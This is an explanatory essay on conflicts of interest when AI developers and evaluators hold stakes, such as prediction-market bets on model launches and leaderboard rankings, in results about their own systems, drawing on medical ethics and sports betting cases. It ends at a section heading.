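# Conflicts of interest when AI developers and evaluators have a stake in forecasts and tests of their own systems

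## What counts as a stake in a forecast or an evaluation?

People now trade on results produced by AI companies and the organisations that test their models. On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, where people buy and sell contracts on future events, members of the public can bet on when a company will release its next model or which model will top a public ranking. Some potential traders already know the answer, and some can change it. Many also have other stakes in the results, such as shares in the company, a testing contract or a research grant. Most of the concepts for describing these conflicts come from medicine and sport, which have dealt with similar problems for much longer than AI has.

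Suppose an engineer at an AI company knows that a new model will launch on the 20th of the month. On a prediction market, a contract on whether the company will release it by the end of the month is trading at 60 cents.

### The contract and its price

The engineer is looking at an event contract, which pays 1 dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* (2024) describes how these contracts work. In that filing, the exchange told the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of derivatives, that it would list a contract on the release of OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Traders buy either the Yes side or the No side, at prices from 1 to 99 cents. Once the outcome is known, the exchange pays the holders of the winning side and the others get nothing. Kalshi's *How are prices calculated?* gives the example of a product launch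 that traders think is 70% likely. The Yes side costs 70 cents and the No side costs 30 cents, so the two buyers together put up the whole dollar, and anything the engineer wins comes from somebody on the No side.

Nechepurenko (2026), in *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets*, writes the buyer's profit before fees as N(Y − p), where N is the number of contracts, p is the price in dollars, and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true chance of the event is q, the average profit is N(q − p). When the price is 60 cents and the true chance is 60%, the buyer makes nothing on average, because a 60% chance of gaining 40 cents cancels a 40% chance of losing 60. At the same price, an outsider who correctly puts the chance at 70% makes 10 cents a contract on average, but loses three bets in ten. The engineer makes 40 cents a contract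 nearly every time, though q is a little under 1 because launches sometimes slip at the last minute.

A thousand contracts cost the engineer $600 and pay $1,000. The GPT-4.5 contract capped each member's possible loss at $25,000, enough to buy about 41,700 contracts at this price and earn about $16,700. If the engineer instead knew that the launch had slipped into the next month, buying No at 40 cents would earn a larger profit of 60 cents per contract, or 150%.

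A price of 60 cents can be read as a 60% chance. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) checked 313,972 Kalshi prices from 2021 to April 2025 against the outcomes. Prices were good predictors on the whole and improved as closing time approached. They were least accurate for the cheapest contracts, and people who paid under 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money. About two-thirds of the prices were below 10 cents or above 90, so there is less evidence about mid-range prices like that of the engineer's contract. Still, 60 cents is a fair summary of what people without inside information believe. Inside information here means non-public information that would move the price if it were public.

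The sums at stake are growing. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) put trading across all subjects on the prediction markets registered with the agency at more than $25 billion in 2025.

### Who decides the answer

Every event contract needs a resolution source, which is the page, body or measurement that decides how it pays out. Under *MODELRELEASE*, Kalshi's template for contracts on AI launches, that source is the AI company itself. A release to only some paying members counts under this template, but a closed beta, meaning a trial for invited users, does not. Under the GPT-4.5 contract, by contrast, a beta or test version was enough for the contract to resolve Yes. An engineer who knew only that something would ship on the 20th could therefore win a bet under one set of terms and lose it under the other.

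A model's name can decide who gets paid on a prediction market. *GPT-6 Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) reports that in early September 2026 Kalshi ran two contracts on what traders took to be the same forthcoming OpenAI model. The contract on a release of "Astra" before October 1 traded at 98 to 99 cents, while the one on a model called GPT-6 or greater traded at 87 to 89. The gap of about ten cents reflected traders' doubt about the name, which people at OpenAI would choose.

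For contracts on rankings, the source is whoever runs the leaderboard, a public ranking of models by test score or users' votes. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* uses the top model on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard at 10:00 a.m. Eastern time on a stated day. Ties are broken by higher score, then by more votes, then by earlier release. Later revisions do not count, so the result stands even if the operator corrects a mistake at noon. Kalshi has used the operator of LiveBench, a benchmark or standard test for models, in the same way.

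On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and others then have two hours to challenge it. If a second proposal is also challenged, the holders of a crypto token called UMA vote on the answer. They apply the contract's written rules rather than its title, and those rules can be unclear. Polymarket ran a market on its own plans, in which traders bet more than $59 million on whether it would launch a US platform before the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025). In November the company let in a small group of testers. Traders could not agree whether that made the platform "live", and the question went to a vote.

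### Four ways to profit

Nechepurenko distinguishes four ways to make money from an event contract, and the engineer's contract can illustrate all of them.

One way to profit is to forecast better than other people. An outsider might study the company's past releases and conclude that a price of 60 cents is too low. Another way is to know something that isn't public, as the engineer does, without changing the outcome.

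A trader can also profit by moving the price. They might buy enough Yes contracts to lift it from 60 to 70 cents, hope that others mistake the rise for news, and sell to them before it falls back. This trader need not care whether the model launches. The money needed depends on how many offers are waiting, and on Kalshi there may be few. Bürgi and colleagues cite an inflation contract in May 2025 on which only $33.60 of Yes contracts was available at the best price of 32 cents, with a further $3,336 at 33 cents. The median contract in their sample attracted $8,982 in total. Thin trading makes prices easier to move, but it also limits how much an insider can buy before others notice.

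The last way is to change the event or its resolution. The engineer could delay a bug fix until the launch slips past the end of the month. This is outcome manipulation, a term that here also covers tampering with the measurement of an event. Nechepurenko classifies interference with resolution separately because the remedy differs. An example is trying to sway a token vote on whether a limited trial counts as a release. Whoever runs the event is responsible for protecting it, while the ruling is the responsibility of whoever governs the exchange's procedure.

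These cases are hard to tell apart from trading records alone. A large, well-timed purchase before a launch may reflect skill, lawful private knowledge, a breach of confidence or sabotage, and Nechepurenko argues that only evidence about the trader's identity, duties, sources and conduct can show which it was. Having better information does not by itself make a trade illegal. The rules Polymarket published in March 2026 reflect the same distinctions. They forbid trading on confidential information in breach of a duty, and separately forbid trading by anyone with enough authority or influence to affect the outcome, whatever that person knows.

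### When a stake becomes a conflict

A stake is anything a person or organisation gains or loses depending on a result. An outsider who studies release patterns and bets on a launch has a stake in it, but has no duty to anyone connected with it. An engineer working on the launch does have such a duty, and a conflict of interest requires a duty as well as a stake.

The usual definition comes from the political philosopher Dennis Thompson, writing about medicine. Thompson's (1993) *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* describes conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". In the wording reproduced in Spevick's (2003) *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, the primary interest might be a patient's welfare or the validity of research, and the secondary one financial gain. In 2009 a US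 medical committee built on this definition in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which defines a conflict as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence, whether or not that influence occurs.

Suppose the engineer has bought the thousand Yes contracts, and a week before launch a safety test finds a fault that may justify a delay. The engineer's primary duty is to give the company an honest view of the fault, but a delay past the end of the month would cost the engineer $1,000, made up of the $600 already paid and $400 of expected profit. The conflict of interest exists from the moment of the purchase, even if the engineer reports the fault within the hour.

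The committee's reasons for acting in advance, rather than only against people who misbehave, are largely practical. Outsiders can seldom establish a motive, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Judging the decision itself is no easier, because many decisions are close calls and the people competent to assess them may do so only after the harm is done. In a passage that appears in *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals*, Thompson wrote that the rules do not assume that most doctors or researchers let money sway them, only that it is often close to impossible to tell which ones do. Public confidence matters too, because a sound test result is much less useful if its readers have good reason to doubt the tester.

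The committee does not count conflicts of obligation as conflicts of interest. In a conflict of obligation, two proper duties conflict, such as a doctor's duty of confidentiality to an infectious patient and the duty to protect someone the patient might harm. An AI tester who has promised secrecy and then finds a danger to the public faces the same kind of conflict, and neither choice brings personal gain.

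### The stakes in AI

Bets are the newest stake in AI results and the easiest to measure. The other stakes differ in how they change when a model does well or badly.

| Stake | If the model does well | If the model does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Bet | Yes side usually pays | No side usually pays |
| Shares and options | Tend to gain value | Tend to lose value, unless the holder has bet against the company or owns shares in a rival |
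| Bonus | Pays if it rewards launches or scores | Pays if it rewards finding faults |
| Evaluation contract | A pleased client may renew | A flat fee stays the same, and a striking finding may attract other clients |
| Grant | Money may follow high scores | Funders worried about risk may give more |
| Reputation | Builders gain | Critics and those who predicted trouble gain |

Shares and options (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price) are a serious stake by the standards of medicine. The *Position statement on the role of healthcare professionals, patient organizations and industry* says that owning part of a drug company creates a great risk of conflict, because a good trial result can directly benefit a professional involved in it. It also assumes that the risk grows with the value of the interest. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the National Academies committee cites research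 suggesting that even small gifts can influence decisions, sometimes without the recipient noticing. A $600 bet may be worth far less than an engineer's shares and still influence one particular decision more, because the whole bet depends on a single date. Shares give staff a reason to want their company's model to succeed, but a bet on the No side of a contract lets them profit from a delay or a poor score.

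Evaluation contracts and grants matter most to evaluators, the people and organisations that test models and report the results. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when they take money from, or sell services to, the developers whose models they test. It also describes how investors, government agencies and foundations allocate money partly by benchmark scores, which directs capital to high scorers and makes high scores still more valuable. The paper maps these incentives and adds a simulation, but it does not count how many tests such money has biased. A group that depends on grants for studying dangerous models has the opposite incentive, to find danger, and that deserves equal suspicion.

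Reputation is the most disputed kind of stake. The committee counts professional advancement and recognition among secondary interests. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues that a researcher's training, job and curiosity about a subject are part of the role itself. If each of them counted as a conflict, no competent person would be free of one. This objection is stronger against long lists of beliefs and affiliations than against the case of an evaluator who has publicly staked their career on a model failing and is now grading its test. Rules focus on money mainly for convenience. The committee considered financial gain more objective and easier to quantify than other motives, and so easier to regulate fairly, but not necessarily more corrupting.

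### Athletes, referees and leagues

The way sport sorts people by role applies fairly well to AI. Lab staff resemble athletes because they know things about their own condition that the public does not, and their effort affects the result. Evaluators resemble referees, whose rulings become the result and who should not care which side wins. Companies and leaderboard operators resemble leagues, which set the calendar or the rules of competition, hold the official data, and have businesses to run.

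The comparison with sport is weakest where one organization fills several roles. AI companies often test their own models, and Dave and colleagues note that leading developers have tied deployment decisions to capability thresholds that they assess internally. Such a company is both player and referee, and under Kalshi's launch-date terms it also announces the official result. An independent evaluator can likewise act as both league and referee if it designs a benchmark, publishes the scores and decides when to retire it. Timing is also different, because a football match starts in public at an advertised time, while a company can move an unannounced launch by a week without outsiders noticing. An engineer who knows the launch date may therefore also be able to change it.

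## What may athletes and referees not bet on, and how are the bans enforced?

Sports bodies try to stop athletes from using inside information or manipulating results mainly by forbidding them to bet, and they apply the same bans to referees. The bans differ in how much of the sport they cover, who is subject to them and how severe the penalties are.

### The rules

Under Major League Baseball (MLB) Rule 21, a player, umpire, official or employee who bets on a baseball game is ineligible for one year if they have "no duty to perform" in that game, and permanently if they do. The size of the bet and the side it backs don't affect the penalty. MLB requires clubs to post the rule in every clubhouse in English and Spanish. Pomrenke's *No Duty to Perform* reports that club owners approved it in January 1927, after allegations that the stars Ty Cobb and Tris Speaker had conspired to fix a game.

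MLB has since widened the ban. In the memo *MLB Policy on Sports Betting*, league commissioner Manfred (2020) told club staff and owners not to bet on baseball or softball at any level, including high school, or on player trades and the annual draft. They may still place legal bets on other sports.

In England, the Football Association (FA) bans most players, managers, club employees and match officials from betting on football anywhere in the world, or on related matters such as transfers, team selection and the hiring of managers (*Rules of the Association*, 2026). A Premier League defender, for example, cannot put £5 on a second-division match in Brazil. The worldwide ban replaced a narrower one in August 2014, as the FA's *New football betting rules explained via video and visits* (2014) announced. A narrower rule still applies to lower-grade match officials and people at small clubs.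 They may bet on football, including the World Cup final, but not on a competition they have taken part in that season, a match they can influence, or any club in their own league.

The betting ban in tennis covers the widest range of people. The International Tennis Integrity Agency's rulebook, the *Tennis Anti-Corruption Program* (2026), applies to coaches, doctors, agents, family members and tournament guests as well as players and officials. None of them may bet on any tennis, and they can remain bound by the rules for two years after their last event. The agency's definition of a wager includes "any other form of financial speculation on the outcome of an unpredictable event", which looks broad enough to cover an event contract on an exchange as well as a bet with a bookmaker.

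What people in the NFL may bet on depends on their job. The league bans players from betting on its games or on events such as the draft, and from gambling at all while at team facilities or travelling with the team. Away from work, they may bet on other sports. Coaches and staff may not bet on any sport, even though many of them, such as accountants, have far less influence over results than players do. Players probably have looser rules because they have more bargaining power. The league negotiates their penalties with their union, as it did for the 2023 changes reported in *NFL reinstating Lions WR Jameson Williams, Titans OL Nicholas Petit-Frere effective Monday*. Since then, a player who bets on an NFL game has faced at least a year's suspension, or two years if his own team was playing. Fixing a game brings a permanent ban.

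Insiders could easily evade a betting ban by telling their friends what they know, so most codes also restrict sharing information. An FA participant who passes on non-public information commits an offence if the recipient uses it to bet, unless the participant can prove that they did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that this would happen. Tennis players and officials commit an offence if they sell inside information, or if they share it when they should have realised that someone might bet on it and someone apparently did.

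Inside information also includes an organisation's plans. In December 2020 an FA commission banned the England defender Kieran Trippier for ten weeks and fined him £70,000 because he had told friends about his coming move to Atlético Madrid, and they bet on it. A transfer is a business decision with a date and a counterparty, so this case is closer to a leaked AI launch than match-fixing is. The case also shows that bans are hard to enforce across borders. LawInSport's *Betting On Inside Information In Football* describes how the international part of the ban lapsed for a few days, when Trippier could play in Spain while suspended in England.

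### Betting on oneself to win

The best-known offender against Rule 21 is Pete Rose, the major leagues' all-time hits leader and later manager of the Cincinnati Reds. In August 1989, after an investigation by the lawyer John Dowd, he agreed to go on baseball's permanently ineligible list. He denied betting on baseball for nearly 15 years, then admitted in a 2004 autobiography that he had bet on the Reds, but said he had never bet against them (Emory Law, 2015). Investigators did not show otherwise. If his account is true, he bet only on his team to win, which was what the club paid him to help it do.

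Bets like these can still distort how a manager uses his players. Suppose a manager bets $2,000, the usual size of Rose's bets according to the Los Angeles Times (2015), at even odds on his team to win tonight. He has one rested relief pitcher, who would raise the team's chance of winning by 10 percentage points tonight or 12 points tomorrow. The club would be better off if he saved the pitcher for tomorrow. But the manager will be $4,000 better off if the team wins tonight than if it loses, so an extra 10 points of winning chance are worth $400 to him. He gains no money by saving the pitcher, because he has no bet on tomorrow's game. A manager who bets on some of the 162 games in a season has many chances to use pitchers when the club would do better to rest them.

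A manager who bet the same amount on every game would not have this reason to favour one over another. Rose claimed to have done this, but the evidence contradicts him. *Entries in long-hidden notebook show Pete Rose bet on baseball as player* (Weinbaum and Quinn, 2015) published pages from a notebook kept by an associate who had placed bets for him in 1986, when Rose was both playing for the Reds and managing them. In his ruling later in 2015, Manfred noted that the notebook showed no bets on some Reds games (*Text of Manfred's decision rejecting Rose's reinstatement*, Sports Illustrated, 2015). People who knew about the betting could have concluded that Rose backed the team only when he expected it to win. A bookmaker who takes $2,000 from the manager on Monday and Tuesday and nothing on Wednesday has reason to think the manager is less confident about Wednesday's game, even if the manager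 says nothing and tries his hardest to win it.

Debt is another danger, even if the manager bets on his team to win every game. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), Dowd's report found that Rose lost $67,900 to one bookmaker in the first month of the 1987 season. A bookmaker owed that much can ask for news of an injured pitcher instead of cash, or threaten to expose the bets. There is no proof that anyone made Rose such an offer, but the basketball player Jontay Porter accepted one years later.

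Clubs may still pay people for winning. English football clubs commonly pay their players a bonus for each win, and baseball players share some of the ticket money from the playoffs, with the largest share going to the champions. The most important difference between a bonus and a bet is that a player can't arrange for a bonus to pay him for losing. The employer also sets the terms, which normally apply to every match in a competition, so the player can't choose which matches to back and bookmakers can't learn anything from his choices. If he loses, he forgoes the bonus but owes nothing.

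The source of a payment matters as much as what it rewards. Under Rule 21, a pitcher who accepts a gift from a rival club's player for beating a third team is banned for at least three years, even though the gift rewards winning. An umpire who accepts any reward for a decision is banned permanently. It would make no sense for a league to pay a referee a win bonus, because referees don't play for either side.

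A launch bonus at an AI company is closer to a win bonus than to a bet, since the employer chose it and can change it. It may still be a bad idea, because it gives staff a reason to play down faults found the week before release. But the company knows about that incentive and can correct for it, which it can't do for an employee's prediction market bet that it doesn't know about.

Rose applied for reinstatement in 2015. Manfred wrote that his only concern was whether Rose might break the rules again if allowed to work in baseball. At their meeting, Rose first said he no longer bet on baseball, then admitted that he still did, legally. Manfred refused the application. Rose died in September 2024, and his family asked again. In a letter to their lawyer, Manfred (2025) wrote that Rule 21 is meant to keep risky people out of the sport and to deter others. He reasoned that a dead man poses no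 risk and that a lifetime ban deters as much as any penalty could. On 13 May 2025 he therefore ruled that permanent ineligibility ends at death. According to MLB's *Major League Baseball issues policy decision on permanent ineligibility status after death* (2025), the decision also covered 16 other dead men, including Shoeless Joe Jackson and his teammates from the scandal over the 1919 World Series. The decision allowed Rose to be considered for the Hall of Fame without overturning any finding about what he had done. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the relevant Hall of Fame committee next votes in 2027.

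### Three cases against athletes

In April 2024 the National Basketball Association (NBA) banned Jontay Porter, a little-used centre for the Toronto Raptors, for life. The NBA found that he had told a bettor about his health before a game on 20 March, in which he played for three minutes before leaving, saying he was ill. Another bettor had staked $80,000 on a combination of bets that Porter would have a poor game, which would have paid $1.1 million. The bookmaker thought it odd that anyone would risk so much on such an obscure player, so it froze the bet and never paid out. Bookmakers and a monitoring firm then alerted the league.

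The NBA also found that Porter had used an associate's account to place at least 13 bets on NBA games, totalling $54,094, with a net gain of $21,965. He played in none of those games, but some of the bets included a Raptors loss. In July 2024 he pleaded guilty in federal court to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. Prosecutors said he had large gambling debts and that his creditors had pressed him to clear them by leaving games early.

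MLB made infielder Tucupita Marcano permanently ineligible in June 2024 for betting on baseball, though he wasn't known to have fixed any games. FanGraphs' *This Is How It Has to Work* reports that he bet about $150,000 on baseball through legal sportsbooks, including 25 bets on Pittsburgh Pirates games while he was on the team's injured list. He was unable to play in those games, but he was receiving treatment at the Pirates' stadium and could have learned information useful for betting there. MLB said he won only 4.3% of his bets on major-league games. A legal sportsbook had reported the accounts to the league that March, several months after the last of the bets. MLB also suspended four other players for a year for betting on games in which they had no part. In its announcement, quoted by The Nats Report, the league said it found no sign in the betting data that anyone had manipulated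 any of the games.

Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz, both pitchers for the Cleveland Guardians, were convicted in December 2026 in a case about bets on individual pitches. Bookmakers take proposition ("prop") bets on details of a game, such as how fast the next pitch will be or whether it will be a ball or a strike. Prosecutors alleged that from May 2023 Clase agreed with bettors in advance what certain pitches would be, sometimes during a game, and often threw the ball into the dirt to make sure that the pitch counted as a ball (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, *Two Current Major League Baseball Players Charged in Sports Betting*, 2025). They said that Ortiz joined in June 2025, for $5,000 to throw a ball in one game and $7,000 to throw one in another, and that Clase took the same amounts for arranging the pitches. Before the second game, Clase allegedly withdrew $50,000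 in cash and gave $15,000 of it to a bettor to stake on Ortiz's pitch.

The trial focused on 20 pitches, 18 of them Clase's, according to News 12 Westchester's *Cleveland Guardians pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz convicted in gambling conspiracy* (2026). Prosecutors said the gamblers won at least $460,000. Several of the gamblers testified about the tips they had received. Prosecutors read messages about "roosters" and "killing chickens" as code, but the defence said they were about cockfighting. Ortiz's lawyer told the jury that none of the 20,000 exhibits showed her client communicating with a bettor.

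On 7 December the jury convicted Clase on all four charges. It convicted Ortiz of conspiracy to launder money and acquitted him of the other three charges. Action News Jax's *Guardians closer Emmanuel Clase found guilty in MLB pitch-rigging trial* (2026) reported the next day that Clase faces up to 65 years in prison and Ortiz up to 20, and that both were free on bail with no sentencing date set. *Dieciocho lanzamientos y un veredicto* (Pereiro, 2026) noted that MLB had not yet announced its own ruling.

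Clase was in the fourth season of a five-year, $20 million contract, so small bribes can evidently tempt even well-paid players. The pitches also required little sacrifice from him, because one deliberate ball rarely decides a game. People at an AI company face a similar temptation when a bet depends on a detail they consider trivial, such as whether a model comes out on a Tuesday or a Wednesday.

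### Referees

A referee can influence any game without seeming to do anything unusual, because every game contains close calls. Officials in some sports also produce the data that settle bets. In its one-page guide, ITIA (2026) tells tennis officials not to accept money to manipulate or delay scoring data. If an umpire waits even a few seconds before entering a point on the electronic scoreboard, an accomplice in the stands can bet on a point that is already over. Similarly, an AI evaluator who holds back a finished test score for an afternoon gives anyone who knows the score time to bet on it.

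Tim Donaghy refereed in the NBA for 13 seasons. In 2003 he began betting on games through a friend, including games he officiated. From December 2006 he sold his picks to a professional gambler for $2,000, and later $5,000, per winning pick. He knew which referees would work which games before the public did, how those referees got on with particular players and coaches, and which players were hurt. The league's own checks did not catch him. FBI agents heard about him while investigating the Gambino crime family and told the NBA in June 2007. He resigned, pleaded guilty that August to two conspiracy charges, and was sentenced in July 2008 to 15 months in prison.

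Whether Donaghy fixed games is still in dispute. Prosecutors told the court they had no evidence that he had ever deliberately made a call to win a bet, though he accepted that having money on a game might have affected his refereeing subconsciously. Lawrence Pedowitz, the lawyer the NBA hired to review the affair, found no basis for disagreeing with the prosecutors. In 2019 ESPN compared Donaghy's foul calls with movements in the betting odds and concluded that he had fixed games. Even with video of every call, expert reviewers and a guilty plea, nobody could establish his intent. The National Academies committee gave the difficulty of establishing intent as a reason for acting on conflicts in advance. The NBA removed one source of inside information with a simple change, publishing the referees' assignments on the morning of each game.

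Major League Baseball (MLB) fired umpire Pat Hoberg although it never found that he had bet on baseball. In February 2024 a sportsbook alerted the league to his accounts. Investigators found that he had shared betting accounts with a friend, a professional poker player, and had bet on other sports himself. Between April 2021 and November 2023 the friend used those accounts to place 141 bets on baseball, totaling almost $214,000, and made a profit of nearly $35,000. Eight of the bets were on games that Hoberg had worked as an umpire or replay official. MLB saw no pattern in those eight that suggested manipulation.

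The two men had also deleted their messages to each other. MLB dismissed Hoberg, and in February 2025 Manfred upheld the decision, saying that sharing the accounts and deleting the messages created at least an appearance of impropriety. He allowed Hoberg to apply for reinstatement from the spring of 2026. The deleted messages might have shown whether Hoberg was passing on information, and letting officials off whenever such records were missing would give them a reason to destroy evidence.

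On 27 October 2025 the president of the Turkish Football Federation, İbrahim Hacıosmanoğlu, announced the results of a check of referees against official betting records. Of the 571 active referees in the professional leagues, 371 had betting accounts and 152 had placed bets. Some had bet only once, but ten had bet more than 10,000 times each, and one had made 18,227 bets. The 152 included seven referees and 15 assistant referees from the top level. Four days later the federation's disciplinary board suspended 149 referees and assistants for between eight and 12 months, while inquiries into the other three continued. In November the federation also provisionally suspended 1,024 players and postponed lower-division matches for two weeks so that clubs could find replacements.

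These numbers count the referees who broke the rule, not the matches they fixed. Having a betting account does not prove that a referee placed a bet, and a referee who bets on football has not necessarily bet on his own matches. FIFA, world football's governing body, still forbids players, referees and officials to bet on any football match. The penalty is a fine of at least 100,000 Swiss francs and a ban of up to three years. More than a quarter of Turkey's professional referees had placed bets, some for years, before anyone compared the list of referees with the list of betting account holders.

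### What monitoring catches

Insiders usually win their money from bookmakers, so bookmakers have good reason to look for them. The NFL pays two outside firms to watch odds and betting patterns on every game and send alerts in real time. In June 2025 one of those firms, IC360, warned sportsbooks about unusual betting on two of Ortiz's pitches, and MLB put him on leave within days. Monitoring works best against people who bet under their own names, as Marcano did, and against large bets on minor events, as in Porter's case.

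By then, according to prosecutors, Clase had been rigging pitches for about two years. He was a star whose pitches attracted plenty of ordinary betting, and his friends placed hundreds of bets under their own names. Monitoring also does little to detect bets placed outside the legal market. Rose and Donaghy both dealt with illegal bookmakers or private gamblers, and exposing them took informants and police work. Nobody can count the insiders who were never caught, so the number of known cases is a poor guide to how common the problem is. *News 12 Westchester*'s report lists four former NBA players charged with helping gamblers rig bets. Porter was the first of them to plead guilty.

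The NFL has the most encouraging figures. It suspended one player for gambling in 2022, ten in 2023 and none in the following two years, according to Jones in *How the NFL’s two-pronged gambling education strategy is keeping players on the field*. The league gives much of the credit to compulsory training. That may be right, but the league also softened the penalties for some offences in 2023, and players who had seen colleagues lose a season's pay may have become better at hiding their bets. The Turkish method of matching a full list of insiders against a full list of betting accounts does not depend on anyone noticing an odd bet. However, it requires the betting companies or the state to hand over customers' names, and it would still miss an account in a relative's name.

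### Uneven penalties and harmless bets

Penalties for similar conduct vary a great deal.

| Who | Conduct | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Kelly, baseball, 2024 | Ten bets, $99 in total, on games in which he had no part | One year |
| Tucupita Marcano, baseball, 2024 | 25 bets on his own club's games while injured, among many others | Permanent ban |
| Calvin Ridley, American football, 2022 | Bets on NFL games, including his own team's, while he was not playing | About one year |
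| Ivan Toney, English football, 2023 | 232 breaches of the betting rules | Eight months |
| Harry Toffolo, English football, 2023 | 375 breaches of the betting rules | Fine and a suspended ban |
| 149 Turkish referees, 2025 | Betting, from a single bet to many thousands | Eight to 12 months |

Marcano and Ridley did much the same thing in different sports, and Ridley was back on the field the year after his suspension. Some of the differences in punishment come from how the rules are written. Baseball's penalties are automatic, which makes them predictable but leaves no room to distinguish betting $99 from betting $99,000. The FA's commissions weigh each case, and they shortened Toney's ban after a psychiatrist diagnosed him with a gambling addiction. That flexibility makes it hard for outsiders to see why one player sat out most of a year and another did not miss a match. Shepherd and Wedderburn's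 *Toney, Toffolo and Tonali* cites this contrast as a reason to question how the FA decides on sanctions.

Kelly's $99 also raises the objection that blanket bans punish people who have done no harm. He had no influence over the games and probably no useful information about them. But a league can check whether someone placed a bet, while checking what they knew at the time is slow and often impossible. Players also change clubs, share agents and talk to old teammates, so someone with no part in tonight's game may well have heard that its starting pitcher has a sore elbow. These seem good enough reasons for a flat ban on betting on one's own sport, but not for the same penalty whatever the amount.

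The reply is much weaker for bets on other sports. The NFL suspended Miles Austin, the New York Jets' receivers coach, for at least a season for betting on sports other than football, the Sun Journal reports. A football coach has no special knowledge of basketball. The remaining argument is that any gambler can fall into debt, but that would apply equally to casino gambling and to the players whom the NFL allows to bet on other sports. In 2023, the league cut the suspension for a player's first bet at work on another sport from six games to two and let two suspended players return early.

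People may also ignore a ban that is too broad, and leagues may not enforce it. After the Donaghy affair, the NBA questioned its referees, whose contracts banned almost all gambling. David Stern, then the commissioner, reported that all of them had broken the ban in some way, more than half of them in casinos, though none had bet on sports with a bookmaker. He punished nobody and relaxed the rule to let referees visit casinos in the off-season.

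## How do sports leagues handle their own financial interest in betting?

The leagues that suspend players for betting also make money from betting. They sell sponsorships and official data to betting companies, and some own shares in the firms that distribute the data. Little of this income depends on who wins a particular game, so a league has much less reason than a gambler to want a certain result. But the income tends to grow with the amount people bet, so a league has a conflict of interest when it advises on which bets are too easy to fix, even if all its advice is sound.

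### Where the money comes from

In August 2026 the NFL signed DraftKings, FanDuel and a newcomer, Fanatics, as its official sportsbooks. They get official data, advertising during games and the use of league and team logos, according to ESPN's *NFL renews DraftKings, FanDuel deals, adds Fanatics*. Earlier that year the league had no official sportsbook, which Barrett Media's *NFL Reportedly Without An Official Sportsbook Partner For First Time Since 2021* attributed mainly to the rising price of data. Sportsbooks that want an NFL sponsorship must buy the data from its exclusive distributor, Genius Sports, which the NFL partly owns. Barrett Media put the league's stake at roughly 9%.

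Much of that stake comes from warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. Front Office Sports' *NFL Acquires More of Genius Sports to Boost Betting, Data* reported that the league gained another 9.5 million warrants when it and Genius extended their contract into early 2030. Of these, 4.5 million vested at once and the rest vest in April 2028. Once the share price is above the set price, each further $1 increase adds $9.5 million to the value of the new warrants. Sportcal reports that Genius's revenue rose 31% in 2025 to $669.5 million, but its loss grew from $63 million to $111.6 million because of the NFL's warrants.

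MLB and the NBA have similar ties to Genius's rival Sportradar. In a US securities filing, Sportradar said it would pay MLB annual licence fees and issue it up to 1,855,724 shares over the life of the agreement. In return, Sportradar became the exclusive worldwide distributor of MLB's betting data. It also provides MLB with integrity services, so the company that helps the league look for suspicious bets also earns money by supplying bookmakers. SportBusiness' *NBA gains equity in Sportradar as part of expanded new deal* reports that the NBA acquired shares in the company too, as part of an expanded data deal.

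The newest income comes from prediction markets. The NHL, North America's main ice hockey league, signed with both Kalshi and Polymarket in October 2025, and Major League Soccer signed with Polymarket in January 2026. MLB named Polymarket its exclusive prediction market partner on 19 March (MLB, 2026). The NBA announced deals with both Kalshi and Polymarket on 26 October (Reynolds, 2026, *NBA strikes deals with prediction markets, with eye on integrity and regulations*).

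MLB has not confirmed how much Polymarket, its exclusive partner, pays. SGI Europe cites press estimates of $150 million to $300 million over three years. Split equally among the 30 clubs, that would be $1.7 million to $3.3 million a year each, less than the $4 million a year that Emmanuel Clase's contract averaged. Clubs can earn more by signing their own deals. Front Office Sports' *NFL Won’t Reach Prediction-Market Deals Before Start of Season* (2026) reports that seven baseball clubs had done so by August 2026, five of them with Kalshi, Polymarket's main competitor.

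The NFL has not signed with prediction markets and does not let its clubs do so. It also bars its new sportsbook partners from using their NFL rights on the prediction markets they run. An analyst quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *NFL Confronts Prediction-Market Bets Embraced by Other Leagues* (2026) thought the league might be giving up hundreds of millions of dollars in sponsorship.

### Owners and players

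Some club owners have had their own ties to the betting business. EQT, an investment firm that backed the data company Sportradar, announced that three owners would join Sportradar's new US advisory board: Ted Leonsis, who owned several teams; Mark Cuban, then owner of the Dallas Mavericks; and Michael Jordan, then owner of the Charlotte Hornets. MLB forbids owners to bet on baseball, but an owner with a stake in a data company can profit from betting without placing a bet.

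The usual remedy for a conflict like this is recusal. An owner with shares in one data company, for example, would take no part when the league chose between that company and a competitor. Recusal doesn't work when the league itself holds the shares, because every club then benefits and no disinterested owner is left to vote.

Players can't bet on their own sport, but some advertise betting on it. The NBA's new deals bar league and team personnel from trading on league events, yet Giannis Antetokounmpo of the Miami Heat has promoted Kalshi, and LeBron James, now with Philadelphia, recently signed with Polymarket. Dellinger (2026) reports in *Polymarket Decides Taking Bets on the Outcome of a Rape Case* that Polymarket has spent millions of dollars on endorsements from James and the retired stars Derek Jeter and Sue Bird. Victor Wembanyama of the San Antonio Spurs has said he will never endorse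 such a site.

A flat endorsement fee is much less dangerous than a bet, since the player earns the same whether his team wins or loses. Shares in an exchange would be worth more if trading grew, but one game would hardly affect their price. Betting contracts about the player himself are probably a larger worry. When a star is deciding whether to change clubs, he, his agent and his family know the answer to a question his sponsor's customers may be trading on.

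### What only the organiser can do

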